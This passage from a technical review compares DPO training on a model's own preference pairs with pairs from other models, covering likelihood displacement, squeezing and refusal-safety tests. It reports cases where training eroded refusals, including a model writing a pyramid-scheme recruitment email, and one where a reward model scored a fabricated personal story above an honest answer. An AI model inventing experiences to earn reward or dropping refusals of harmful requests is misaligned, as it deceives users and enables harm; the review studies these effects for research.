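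The mixture also outperformed two more complicated methods, including HyPO, which runs DPO on borrowed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. HyPO reached 18.1 with the Tülu model and UltraFeedback.

The near-tie between the sources may hide differences between tasks. Llama-3.1's own pairs led by 5.7 points on AlpacaEval's mathematics prompts and 7.0 on its coding prompts, while borrowed pairs led by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Response length did not explain the pattern.

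A plausible reason is that a model can often reach a correct answer in one of several attempts, and the judge then only has to identify it. For a story or a recommendation, a wider range of models may produce something that the model itself would not. But each category contains only a small share of the 805 prompts. With 100 prompts in a category, a win rate of 25% would have a standard error of up to about four points, so the differences on open-ended tasks could easily be due to chance.

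The researchers checked whether the mixture helps only because it makes the responses more varied. They asked Llama-3.1 for different responses and, separately, raised its sampling temperature. Asking for variety gave a win rate of 21.4, below the untrained model's 24.4. Temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave 26.9, 26.8 and 26.2. The mixture reached 29.4, and its training responses had much higher reward scores.

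Diversity that comes from worse writing therefore doesn't help, which suggests that a developer can't easily get UltraFeedback's benefits by making one model's samples more random. The result is still consistent with the two-stage account, which predicts that diversity mainly helps weaker models.

The quality of the borrowed half also mattered. Training on the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward, mixed with an equal number of the model's own pairs, worked better than training on the unfiltered mixture. When the researchers trained on filtered borrowed pairs alone, selecting for quality usually beat selecting the pairs with the highest probability under the SFT model. The probability filter summed log-probabilities without dividing by length, so it favoured short responses and was a weaker test of closeness to the model's own writing than Zhou and colleagues' weight.

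*SIMPLEMIX* found that equal shares of the model's own pairs and pairs from other models gave the highest win rates of the mixtures tested. An earlier study of reinforcement learning outside language models had found that an even mixture was also the most stable, but *SIMPLEMIX* found no clear pattern in how much results varied at different ratios.

### Borrowing only the first few words

In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two models write each response together, whereas in mixing each response comes from a single model. A stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first two, four or eight tokens, and the model to be trained writes the rest. They produce five responses per prompt, and a reward model, ArmoRM, picks the best and the worst to form a pair.

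The method relies on good openings leading to good responses. In a sample from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. The two rewards were identical for responses shorter than 100 tokens, which inflated the correlation, but most of the relationship was probably real.

Wang and colleagues used the weight from *WPO* to measure how closely each kind of data matched the model's own writing. The following results are for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with prompts from UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

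| Source of the responses | Average reward | Match with the model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5's opening, continued by Gemma-2 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5's response, rewritten by Gemma-2 | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |

Borrowing a few words gave most of the improvement in reward and barely changed how well the responses matched the model. Complete rewrites had higher rewards but matched the model less well, and DPO did no better with them than with Gemma-2's own responses. When the researchers trained on the rewrites with the reweighted loss, the AlpacaEval score rose to 75.7, so the poorer match had probably limited the benefit of the rewrites.

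The short openings also helped with other data. On HelpSteer2 prompts, Gemma-2 reached 64.0 with continued responses, 56.7 with its own and 53.0 with Qwen2.5's. With UltraFeedback prompts and Athene-70B as the stronger model, borrowed responses gave 57.2 and continued ones gave 70.1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained less, scoring 48.1 with its own responses and 50.6 with continued ones.

Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers ran the comparison. They searched for good training settings for *InCo-DPO* but used recommended settings for the runs on the model's own pairs. They also sampled the continuations at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the model's own responses. When they sampled continuations at 0.8, Gemma-2 scored 70.6, and the lead over its own pairs fell from 3.5 points to 2.2.

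Higher reward also didn't always mean a better answer. One prompt asked about a time when the respondent had made a difference to someone's life. Writing on its own, Gemma-2 replied that a language model has no personal experiences, and ArmoRM gave this a reward of 0.08. An opening written by Qwen2.5 steered Gemma-2 away from this honest answer, and it made up a story about working as a volunteer tutor, which received 0.23. Training on such a pair would teach the model to invent a past, because the invented story has the higher reward.

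AlpacaEval scores were best with borrowed openings of up to about ten tokens and tended to fall with longer ones, as the data moved away from the model's own writing. Wang and colleagues found that complete responses from Qwen2.5 worked much better than Mistral's own for training Mistral, which had received little training after pretraining. This is another case in which a weak model gained more from good borrowed text than from text that matched its own writing.

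Their results also show that a method of combining sources can fail when the models change. Zhou and colleagues had reported strong results for Llama-3 with reweighted hybrid data. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 in place of GPT-4 Turbo as the stronger writer, training lowered Llama-3's Arena-Hard score from 21.2 to 16.4. They suspect that the model lost earlier abilities. Combining the reweighted loss with continued responses also gave poor results for Llama-3, though not as poor, so the loss or its settings may be part of the cause. Gemma-2 did well with both combinations.

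### The effect of the rest of the recipe

The studies used overlapping models and prompts, so they also show how much depends on choices other than who wrote the responses.

| Study and model | Judge for the pairs | Before training | Borrowed pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Llama-3-8B | PairRM | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| *SIMPLEMIX*, Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
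| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | ArmoRM | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |

All three studies used instruction-tuned Llama models, UltraFeedback prompts and DPO. Training on the model's own pairs gave clearly better results in one study, slightly better results in another and no better results in the third. The difference between the two Llama-3 scores with own pairs, 34.0 and 48.1, is larger than any difference between sources in the table.

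One likely cause is the number of samples. The first study had the model write two responses per prompt, while Wang and colleagues paired the best and worst of five. In their tests, more samples improved the results up to about five, where the gains levelled off. The studies also used different judges and training settings, and no study has varied all of these together. A developer who already has pairs sampled from the reference model might therefore gain more by drawing more samples and using a better judge than by replacing the model's responses with another model's.

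### Training without a reference in the loss

DPO on pairs that the reference model had not written usually improved the models in these studies, as it had in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments. A mismatch between the data and the base model may still do harm. According to Pan and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a 2024 study by Xu, Fu and colleagues, found that it hurts DPO more than PPO. *SIMPLEMIX* objects that earlier comparisons of this kind, including that one, did not hold the training algorithm fixed while changing the source of the data.

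Some losses don't use the reference model. *SimPO* replaces DPO's log-ratio with the response's average log-probability per token and sets a target margin by which the chosen response should exceed the rejected one. The model still starts from the SFT weights, but the loss has no term that keeps it close to them.

Borrowed pairs were still usable. Zhou and colleagues report a win rate of 21.5 for a Mistral model trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback's borrowed pairs, and 20.6 for one trained with DPO. For models trained on their own pairs, Wang and colleagues report 71.4 with SimPO and 68.4 with DPO for Gemma-2, and 50.8 and 48.1 for Llama-3. On Arena-Hard, however, SimPO was slightly behind DPO with Llama-3. ORPO, which like SimPO uses no reference model, did much worse than DPO on the models' own pairs, at 56.2 for Gemma-2 and 38.1 for Llama-3.

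The source of the responses also affected results under *SimPO*, which uses no reference model. Giving Gemma-2 borrowed openings raised its Arena-Hard score from 59.2 to 62.5, similar to the gain under DPO. Neither group used *SimPO* to train the same model once on only its own pairs and once on only borrowed pairs, so it is unclear whether removing the reference changes which kind works better.

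## Measurements of response probabilities during training

DPO training software usually logs the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during a run. Quite often both averages fall, although one would expect the average for the chosen responses to rise.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response to a prompt a probability of 0.30, the rejected response 0.25, and all other responses a combined 0.45. After some training, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. With a beta of 1, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.262, because the chosen response kept two thirds of its probability and the rejected one kept only a fifth. The model is now less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training, even though the loss has improved. The loss also doesn't depend on how the 0.75 is divided among the other responses.

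The average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls during training along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Tang and colleagues saw it in both online and offline runs.

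### How far the curves should fall

When the reference model wrote the pairs, some decline is unavoidable. For responses drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right] \le 0$$

Both responses in a reference-sampled pair are drawn from the reference model, so the average of the two curves must fall as soon as the trained model differs from the reference, at least when there are too many pairs to memorise.

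*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) relays a stronger conclusion from earlier work, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the chosen response. This doesn't follow, because the judge picks the chosen responses, so they aren't a random sample. If the judge always prefers politeness, three quarters of the chosen responses are polite for the model that starts out equally likely to be blunt or polite. Training that model to be polite 90% of the time raises the average log-probability of the chosen responses by 0.04.

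The three-answer example (curt, adequate, thorough, with a beta of 1) gives the opposite result. Curt answers make up 47% of the chosen responses, since many pairs contain nothing better, and the optimal model gives curt answers less than half as often as the reference model did. At the exact optimum, the average log-probability is 0.08 lower than at the start for chosen responses and 0.46 lower for rejected ones. A run that reached this optimum would therefore show likelihood displacement. A developer can conclude very little from a drop in the chosen curve without knowing how large it is and which responses gained probability.

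### Similar responses and shared representations

If every response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step on a single pair would always make the chosen response more likely, because the step would raise that response's score by exactly as much as it lowered the rejected response's score. Displacement on a single pair therefore has to come from parameters that responses share.

Razin and colleagues trace the drop in the preferred response's probability to the last stage of the network. The model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Each token also has its own list, and the model computes the token's score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between those two tokens' lists, which also changes every other token's score.

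A caricature with lists of length one shows what can go wrong. Let the number for "Yes" be 1, for "No" −1 and for "Never" −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training pushes the hidden state upward. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the score of "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never":

| | Start | Hidden state up by 1 | Hidden state up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
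| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| DPO loss, beta of 1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 |

The two negative words are very similar and differ mainly in that "Never" is more negative, so training the model away from that extra negativity also moves it toward "Yes".

The probability of the preferred response can also fall in real models. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses, for 100 steps. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained probability.

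The reversal did occur, but the step-by-step logs show that it was mostly brief in these very small experiments. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 the gains had gone to spelling variants of "no". In the Llama runs, each opposite word was among the three biggest gainers in only one of the five runs, and only early in training.

For longer responses they derive a similarity score, which they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one:

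$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the rejected response's representation overlaps heavily with the chosen one's, and the theory predicts that training on such a pair lowers the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training. To test the prediction, the researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from the bottom to the top of the ranking, and trained a fresh copy of each model on every group. The chosen responses' probability rose in the lowest-scoring groups, and the change was always more negative in groups with higher scores. Two other measures, the number of edits separating the texts and the overlap of their final hidden states, were not useful predictors of the change.

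The raw score has a length bias. Hidden states within a model nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so a long rejected response gets a high score almost regardless of its content. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered with a version of the score that corrects for length.

### Refusal training that made models comply

Their main experiment is directly relevant to reference sampling because it closely follows the original DPO recipe. It aimed to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, about 370 of which were used for training. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses had the same label, the PairRM reward model selected the preferred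 one. Each model trained on its own pairs for one pass, with a beta of 0.1.

Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drops were not a trade of safety for usefulness. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 59 for Gemma and 48 for Llama. A fall of 48 makes a response about 10^21 times less likely.

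For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one wording of "I can't help with that" to another, but it includes no compliant response for training to make less likely. When both refusals became less likely, the probability they lost could go to any other response, and much of it went to compliant ones. Before training, Llama twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

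Breaking ties at random gave much the same outcome, so the judge's preferences about refusals don't explain the result. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

This is the best evidence that drawing pairs from the reference model does not by itself make training stable. The pairs were exactly on-policy at the first step and the loss fell as expected, but the model's behaviour was unstable even though the optimisation was not. Aggressive training explains part of the size of the effect, because the researchers used the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value. They also point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many projects, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

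They tried three remedies:

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| The same, plus a supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% of own pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised loss |
| DPO on other models' pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

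The supervised loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, added to the DPO loss. Filtering worked better than adding this loss, even though it left only about 18 pairs. The chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability after filtering, so filtering helped by changing where that probability went. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

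The last row is not an even comparison, though it appears to favour borrowed data. Each borrowed pair contained one response that people had labelled a refusal and one they had labelled a non-refusal, while most of the models' own pairs contained two refusals. The learning rate was also five times lower. I think the difference comes more from the contrast within pairs than from who wrote them, though sampling twice from a model that usually refuses will usually produce pairs without contrast.

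DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds a similar protection into the preference loss. It subtracts a penalty from the gap between the two implicit rewards whenever the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

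In the example at the start of this section, the chosen response fell from 0.30 to 0.20. With a beta of 1 and a penalty weight λ of 5, the DPO-Positive loss in that example would rise from 0.693 to 1.19, instead of falling to 0.262 as it does under standard DPO. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that an added supervised term reduces displacement, but they did not run DPO-Positive on the refusal task, so its effect there is unknown.

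Both methods have a drawback with reference-sampled pairs because they hold up the probability of every chosen response, including mediocre ones that were chosen only because the other response was no better. In the three-answer example, these include the curt answers, which the optimal model should write less often.

### Pairs with too little contrast

Two samples from one model are often alike, especially when the model behaves consistently. If a model refuses a given prompt 80% of the time, two samples include one refusal and one compliance only 32% of the time, while eight samples include at least one of each 83% of the time. Drawing more candidates and pairing the best with the worst is therefore an easy way to get contrast using only the model's own responses.

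Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied pairs whose two responses had nearly equal ratings. Such pairs are common. In about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, the ratings differ by less than one point. The researchers divided the data set into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. With smaller gaps, the loss fell more slowly and the trained model did worse on AlpacaEval.

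The usual response is to discard such pairs. Pang and colleagues instead run DPO on the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then fine-tune on only the chosen responses from pairs with a gap below 0.5. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 9.4 under DPO to 14.4, and Mistral's from 5.1 to 7.7. On Arena-Hard, however, Llama dropped from 20.4 to 16.6. When they raised the threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the data to fine-tuning, the win rate fell to 3.8.

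Other models wrote those pairs, but one further test used data that *SimPO* had released for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with responses sampled from that model. DPO scored 19.5 and the two-stage method scored 29.5. A rival method that drops difficult pairs scored only 3.3. It had nearly matched DPO on the base model, so something else probably went wrong in this run.

A narrow rating gap doesn't imply a high CHES score, or the reverse. Two quite different answers can earn the same rating, and a correct proof can differ from a wrong one by a single sign. The two studies also favour different remedies. Razin and colleagues got their best results by discarding the most similar pairs, while Pang and colleagues keep the difficult pairs and train the model to imitate the chosen responses. The refusal experiment doesn't settle which works better, because it added a supervised loss to DPO on the same pairs,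 which kept the poorly contrasting ones in training.

### Pushing down text the model already finds unlikely

Borrowed pairs have a different weakness. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect, and it follows from the way models turn scores into probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ its score, so that $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. A step of size $s$ that lowers the log-probability of one token, $y$, changes the scores like this:

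$$z_y \to z_y - s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Each of the other tokens gains in proportion to the probability it already has. Here are four tokens after a step of size 1, first with the least likely one as the target and then with the most likely:

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
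| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Pushing down D raised the probability of A by 0.11, even though D's probability was already close to zero. Most of that increase came from B and C, which training had not targeted. Pushing down A spreads its probability over the other responses, as one would hope.

A rejected response from another model contains more tokens like D. The reference model's own samples mostly contain tokens like A, and downward pushes on these samples cancel out on average, because A's score falls by 0.30 in the 70% of cases where A is the target and rises by 0.70 in the other 30%. At the first step, pushing down the reference model's own samples therefore doesn't systematically shift it toward its most likely outputs, whereas pushing down another model's responses does.

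DPO's weighting of pairs doesn't prevent this at the start, because every pair has the same weight at the first step. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, likewise attributes the problem to such "easy negatives", for which the weighting often doesn't weaken the downward push on their probabilities enough.

The calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. Where the two responses share preceding text, the side effects of the two pushes cancel, so squeezing matters only after the responses have diverged.

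Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs taken from existing data. During DPO, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. Nearly all of these became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen responses. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that puts this much probability on its top-ranked tokens is prone to repeating itself.

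Longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the later decline faster, as the theory predicts, because it leaves the model with more peaked probabilities. However, the experiments ran for eight passes, which is a lot for DPO. They also did not test the model's own pairs, so the claim that own pairs avoid squeezing rests here on the mathematics. That claim applies only early in training, because even a rejected response sampled from the reference model eventually becomes unlikely, and further passes then push down text of the D kind.

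Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses in each pair before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. At that point, the model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This suggests that the original DPO paper's fallback of fine-tuning on the chosen responses would work better if it included the rejected ones too.

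*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the data. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss has high curvature, and uses a training method that avoids them.

### Own and borrowed pairs in the same logs

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of data with the same models in *3D-Properties*. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation of training into merely suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability onto responses outside the data. They derive all three from the DPO loss being more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, which is 4 when the chosen response's probability is 0.20 and the rejected one's is 0.05, and grows as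 training succeeds.

The ratio overstates the imbalance, because training directly adjusts token scores, not probabilities. Measured on those scores, the two pushes are similar in size, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Their simulation, in which a small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, is more persuasive. They set the starting probability of each response in the data to 0.12 to imitate the model's own samples or 0.02 to imitate borrowed text. When both responses started at 0.12, the probability of the best response rose to about 0.6, and little probability shifted to responses outside the data. Even so, the probabilities of the chosen responses fell again when training went on long enough.

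For the full-scale test, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The borrowed alternatives were the data set's own solutions as chosen responses and those of a weaker Qwen model as rejected ones. The table gives the change in log-probability per token and the percentage of fully correct answers on two test sets:

| Chosen / rejected | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
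|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Own / own | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Borrowed / own | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Own / borrowed | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Borrowed / borrowed | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of the model's own pairs to the slow decline of the rejected responses, which is slowest in that row. That row is also the only one in which the chosen responses became less likely, so the best run is the only one with likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The fall is only about 0.8 over a 300-token solution, compared with 48 in the refusal experiment, and the pairs contrasted good solutions with bad ones.

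The scores support training on pairs written by the reference model less firmly than the paper suggests. With 2,000 MATH problems, the standard error is about one point, so the four trained models are hard to tell apart on that benchmark. On SuperCLUE-Math, pairs in which the reference model wrote neither response did just as well. Mixing writers within a pair clearly hurt the scores, probably because the model can then tell the chosen response from the rejected one by style alone, without learning anything about mathematics.

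The gap is much wider for the smaller Baichuan2-13B. It scored 46.3 on SuperCLUE-Math before training, 52.8 after training on the supposedly on-policy pairs, and 39.5 after training on borrowed ones. However, the 33B model wrote the supposedly on-policy pairs. The researchers argue that the two models write alike, but the 13B model gave the solutions a log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 from the 33B model. The result is therefore better evidence about learning from a stronger related model than about reference sampling.

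To slow the fall in the probability of rejected responses, Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which uses separate betas for the chosen and rejected responses. With a beta of 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, MATH accuracy went from 29.9 to 30.1 and SuperCLUE-Math from 80.2 to 81.2, both within the margin of error. On a poetry task, performance peaked near 0.08 and declined at lower settings, where Yan and colleagues suspect that DPO starts to behave like plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) may explain that decline, because it reports that later in training, lowering the probability of rejected responses seems to help the model on material unlike its training data.

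## Tests of the finished model for safety and forgetting

Win rates measure how well a model answers ordinary prompts, not whether it refuses harmful requests or has lost abilities during training. Researchers have tested finished models for both, and the choice of writer for the preference pairs seems to affect refusals much more than general ability. In most of these tests, however, something else changed along with the writer.

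### Refusals after training on different writers' pairs

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sources of preference pairs on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts.

The researchers measured general ability with UltraFeedback prompts and five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Each model's average score varied by at most two points across the sources, but scores on individual benchmarks shifted more, and in opposite directions. All six models scored higher on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones than with their own pairs. Mistral-7B-v0.3, for example, scored 50% with GPT-4o's responses and 39% with its own pairs. On MMLU, a set of exam questions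 in many subjects, the same model scored 37% with GPT-4o's responses and 43% with its own pairs.

To measure safety, they trained fresh copies on prompts from SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful requests, so no finished model took both sets of tests. Each copy then answered 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an answer rated 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks:

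| Chosen / rejected response | What decided the labels | Average of six models | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own / own | Reward model | 14 | 1 | 29 |
| Pool of eleven models | Reward model | 22 | 4 | 39 |
| Both from SafeRLHF | People | 26 | 4 | 41 |
| Pool of six similar models | Reward model | 28 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-4o / own | The writer | 54 | 30 | 66 |
| Larger open models / own | The writer | 55 | 33 | 69 |
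| SafeRLHF's chosen response / own | The writer | 57 | 31 | 69 |

All six models were safest after training on pairs they wrote themselves. Training on pairs in which another writer supplied every chosen response and the model supplied every rejected one made attacks succeed about twice as often as training on pairs drawn entirely from SafeRLHF or a pool of models. Most of the harm therefore came from taking all the chosen responses from one writer and all the rejected ones from another, and much less came from using text the model hadn't written.

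Wang and colleagues stress that a stronger model's responses make especially poor chosen examples. But SafeRLHF's chosen responses did just as badly, and people had picked those from the outputs of fine-tuned Alpaca models, some with only 7 billion parameters.

The fixed roles also meant that no judge checked whether the trained model's own response was the less safe one. If it was a refusal, DPO lowered the probability of that refusal, which could make harmful answers more likely, as happened in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. The researchers describe a version in which a reward model labels the mixed pairs, but their full results don't include it. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of bad labels.

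With 100 requests, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so Qwen2-7B's rates of 27% with its own pairs and 30% with the eleven-model pool are too close to tell apart. The gap between own pairs and fixed-role pairs was at least 29 points on every model, far too large to be chance. That gap also held when the researchers switched to 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

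The ranking of the finished models also depends on the judge. A simpler measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. By that measure, attacks succeeded least often against the model trained on the eleven-model pool, at 36%, compared with 54% for the model trained on its own pairs. GPT-4o's judgments are probably more accurate, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list. Still, own pairs beat the pool only when GPT-4o is the judge. AdvBench's requests are also plainly worded, so the test provides little evidence about disguised hostile prompts.

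### Learning to recognise the writer

The mixed pairs may have failed because their chosen and rejected responses were too easy to tell apart. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, whereas on the model's own pairs it declined slowly and stayed fairly high. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost perfectly, but its scores for the chosen and rejected responses in the model's own pairs overlapped.

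Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the difference in style, not in safety. Very small changes in style are enough to bring the loss close to zero. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and training makes each token in the chosen response 8% more likely and each token in the rejected response 8% less likely. With a beta of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.04, and the pair's weight in later updates falls from 0.5 to 0.04. The model then learns little more from the pair, even if none of those tokens related to refusing.

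Sampling both responses from the reference model removes most of this shortcut, but a judge that prefers longer answers or certain stock phrases can bring it back. The poor mathematics scores that Yan and colleagues got with mixed pairs fit the same explanation.

Across all the models and data sources, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to tell apart. The models were less safe when the pairs were easy to tell apart. They were also less safe when the classifier could barely separate the pairs, probably because the labels then contained too little information about safety.

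The researchers could not identify the shortcut. Training on pairs of SafeRLHF's chosen responses and the model's own had led to a 51% attack success rate. They removed one suspected feature from these pairs at a time. Matching the average lengths gave 49%, deleting stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. With 100 requests, none of these rates differs clearly from 51%. The style account is plausible, but unchecked labels could explain part of the result, and none of the three controls would have corrected the labels.

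### A model that hardly ever refused

One attempt at safety training with a model's own pairs failed. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained the first of two generations of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They paired refusals with harmful answers, both from the model, and ran DPO with a beta of 0.1. The model ranked almost every training pair correctly, and the gap in implicit reward reached 1.03. It still refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four from its own training set.

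The chosen refusals had an implicit reward of 0.85, which at a beta of 0.1 means DPO had made them about 5,000 times more likely. A refusal that began with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never appear. Supervised fine-tuning worked where DPO had not. After training on 1,539 refusals mixed with ordinary examples, the second-generation model refused 97% of 218 harmful requests, up from 1–3%.

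Zero refusals out of 16 is only modest evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17% and the model is small. DPO on other people's pairs also failed in this project, including a run with about 28,000 pairs, so who wrote the pairs was not the main problem. The models in *More is Less* had already trained on safety examples, so they already gave some refusals that further training could strengthen. Training a model on its own pairs seems to strengthen refusals it already gives fairly often, provided the pairs also contain harmful answers to contrast with them.

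### Gold answers against the model's own

When developers teach a model facts, they often fix the roles in each pair, with a correct "gold" answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, hoping to suppress its mistakes. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when the model already knows many of the answers.

The first test used 265 articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was further pretrained on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about those articles. The resulting model became the reference and wrote the rejected response in each of 52,582 preference pairs. A judge model compared these responses with the articles and rated about two thirds of them factually correct. So in most pairs, DPO was lowering the probability of a correct answer because it was worded differently from the chosen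 one. The wording also differed consistently, with the rejected response longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs.

The remedy keeps every pair but reverses the preference where the model's own answer was correct. Let $p$ be the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, and $m = u(y_w) - u(y_l)$ the gap in implicit reward. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m) \;\text{ if } y_l \text{ is wrong}, \qquad -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\log\sigma(-m) \;\text{ if } y_l \text{ is correct}$$

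If one pair in three has a wrong answer, the weight on reversed pairs is one half. For every ordinary pair that pushes the model toward the gold style, two reversed pairs each push it back at half that strength, so the pushes on style cancel and the push toward correct facts remains. The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore keep training short, and half of their training data is general preference pairs.

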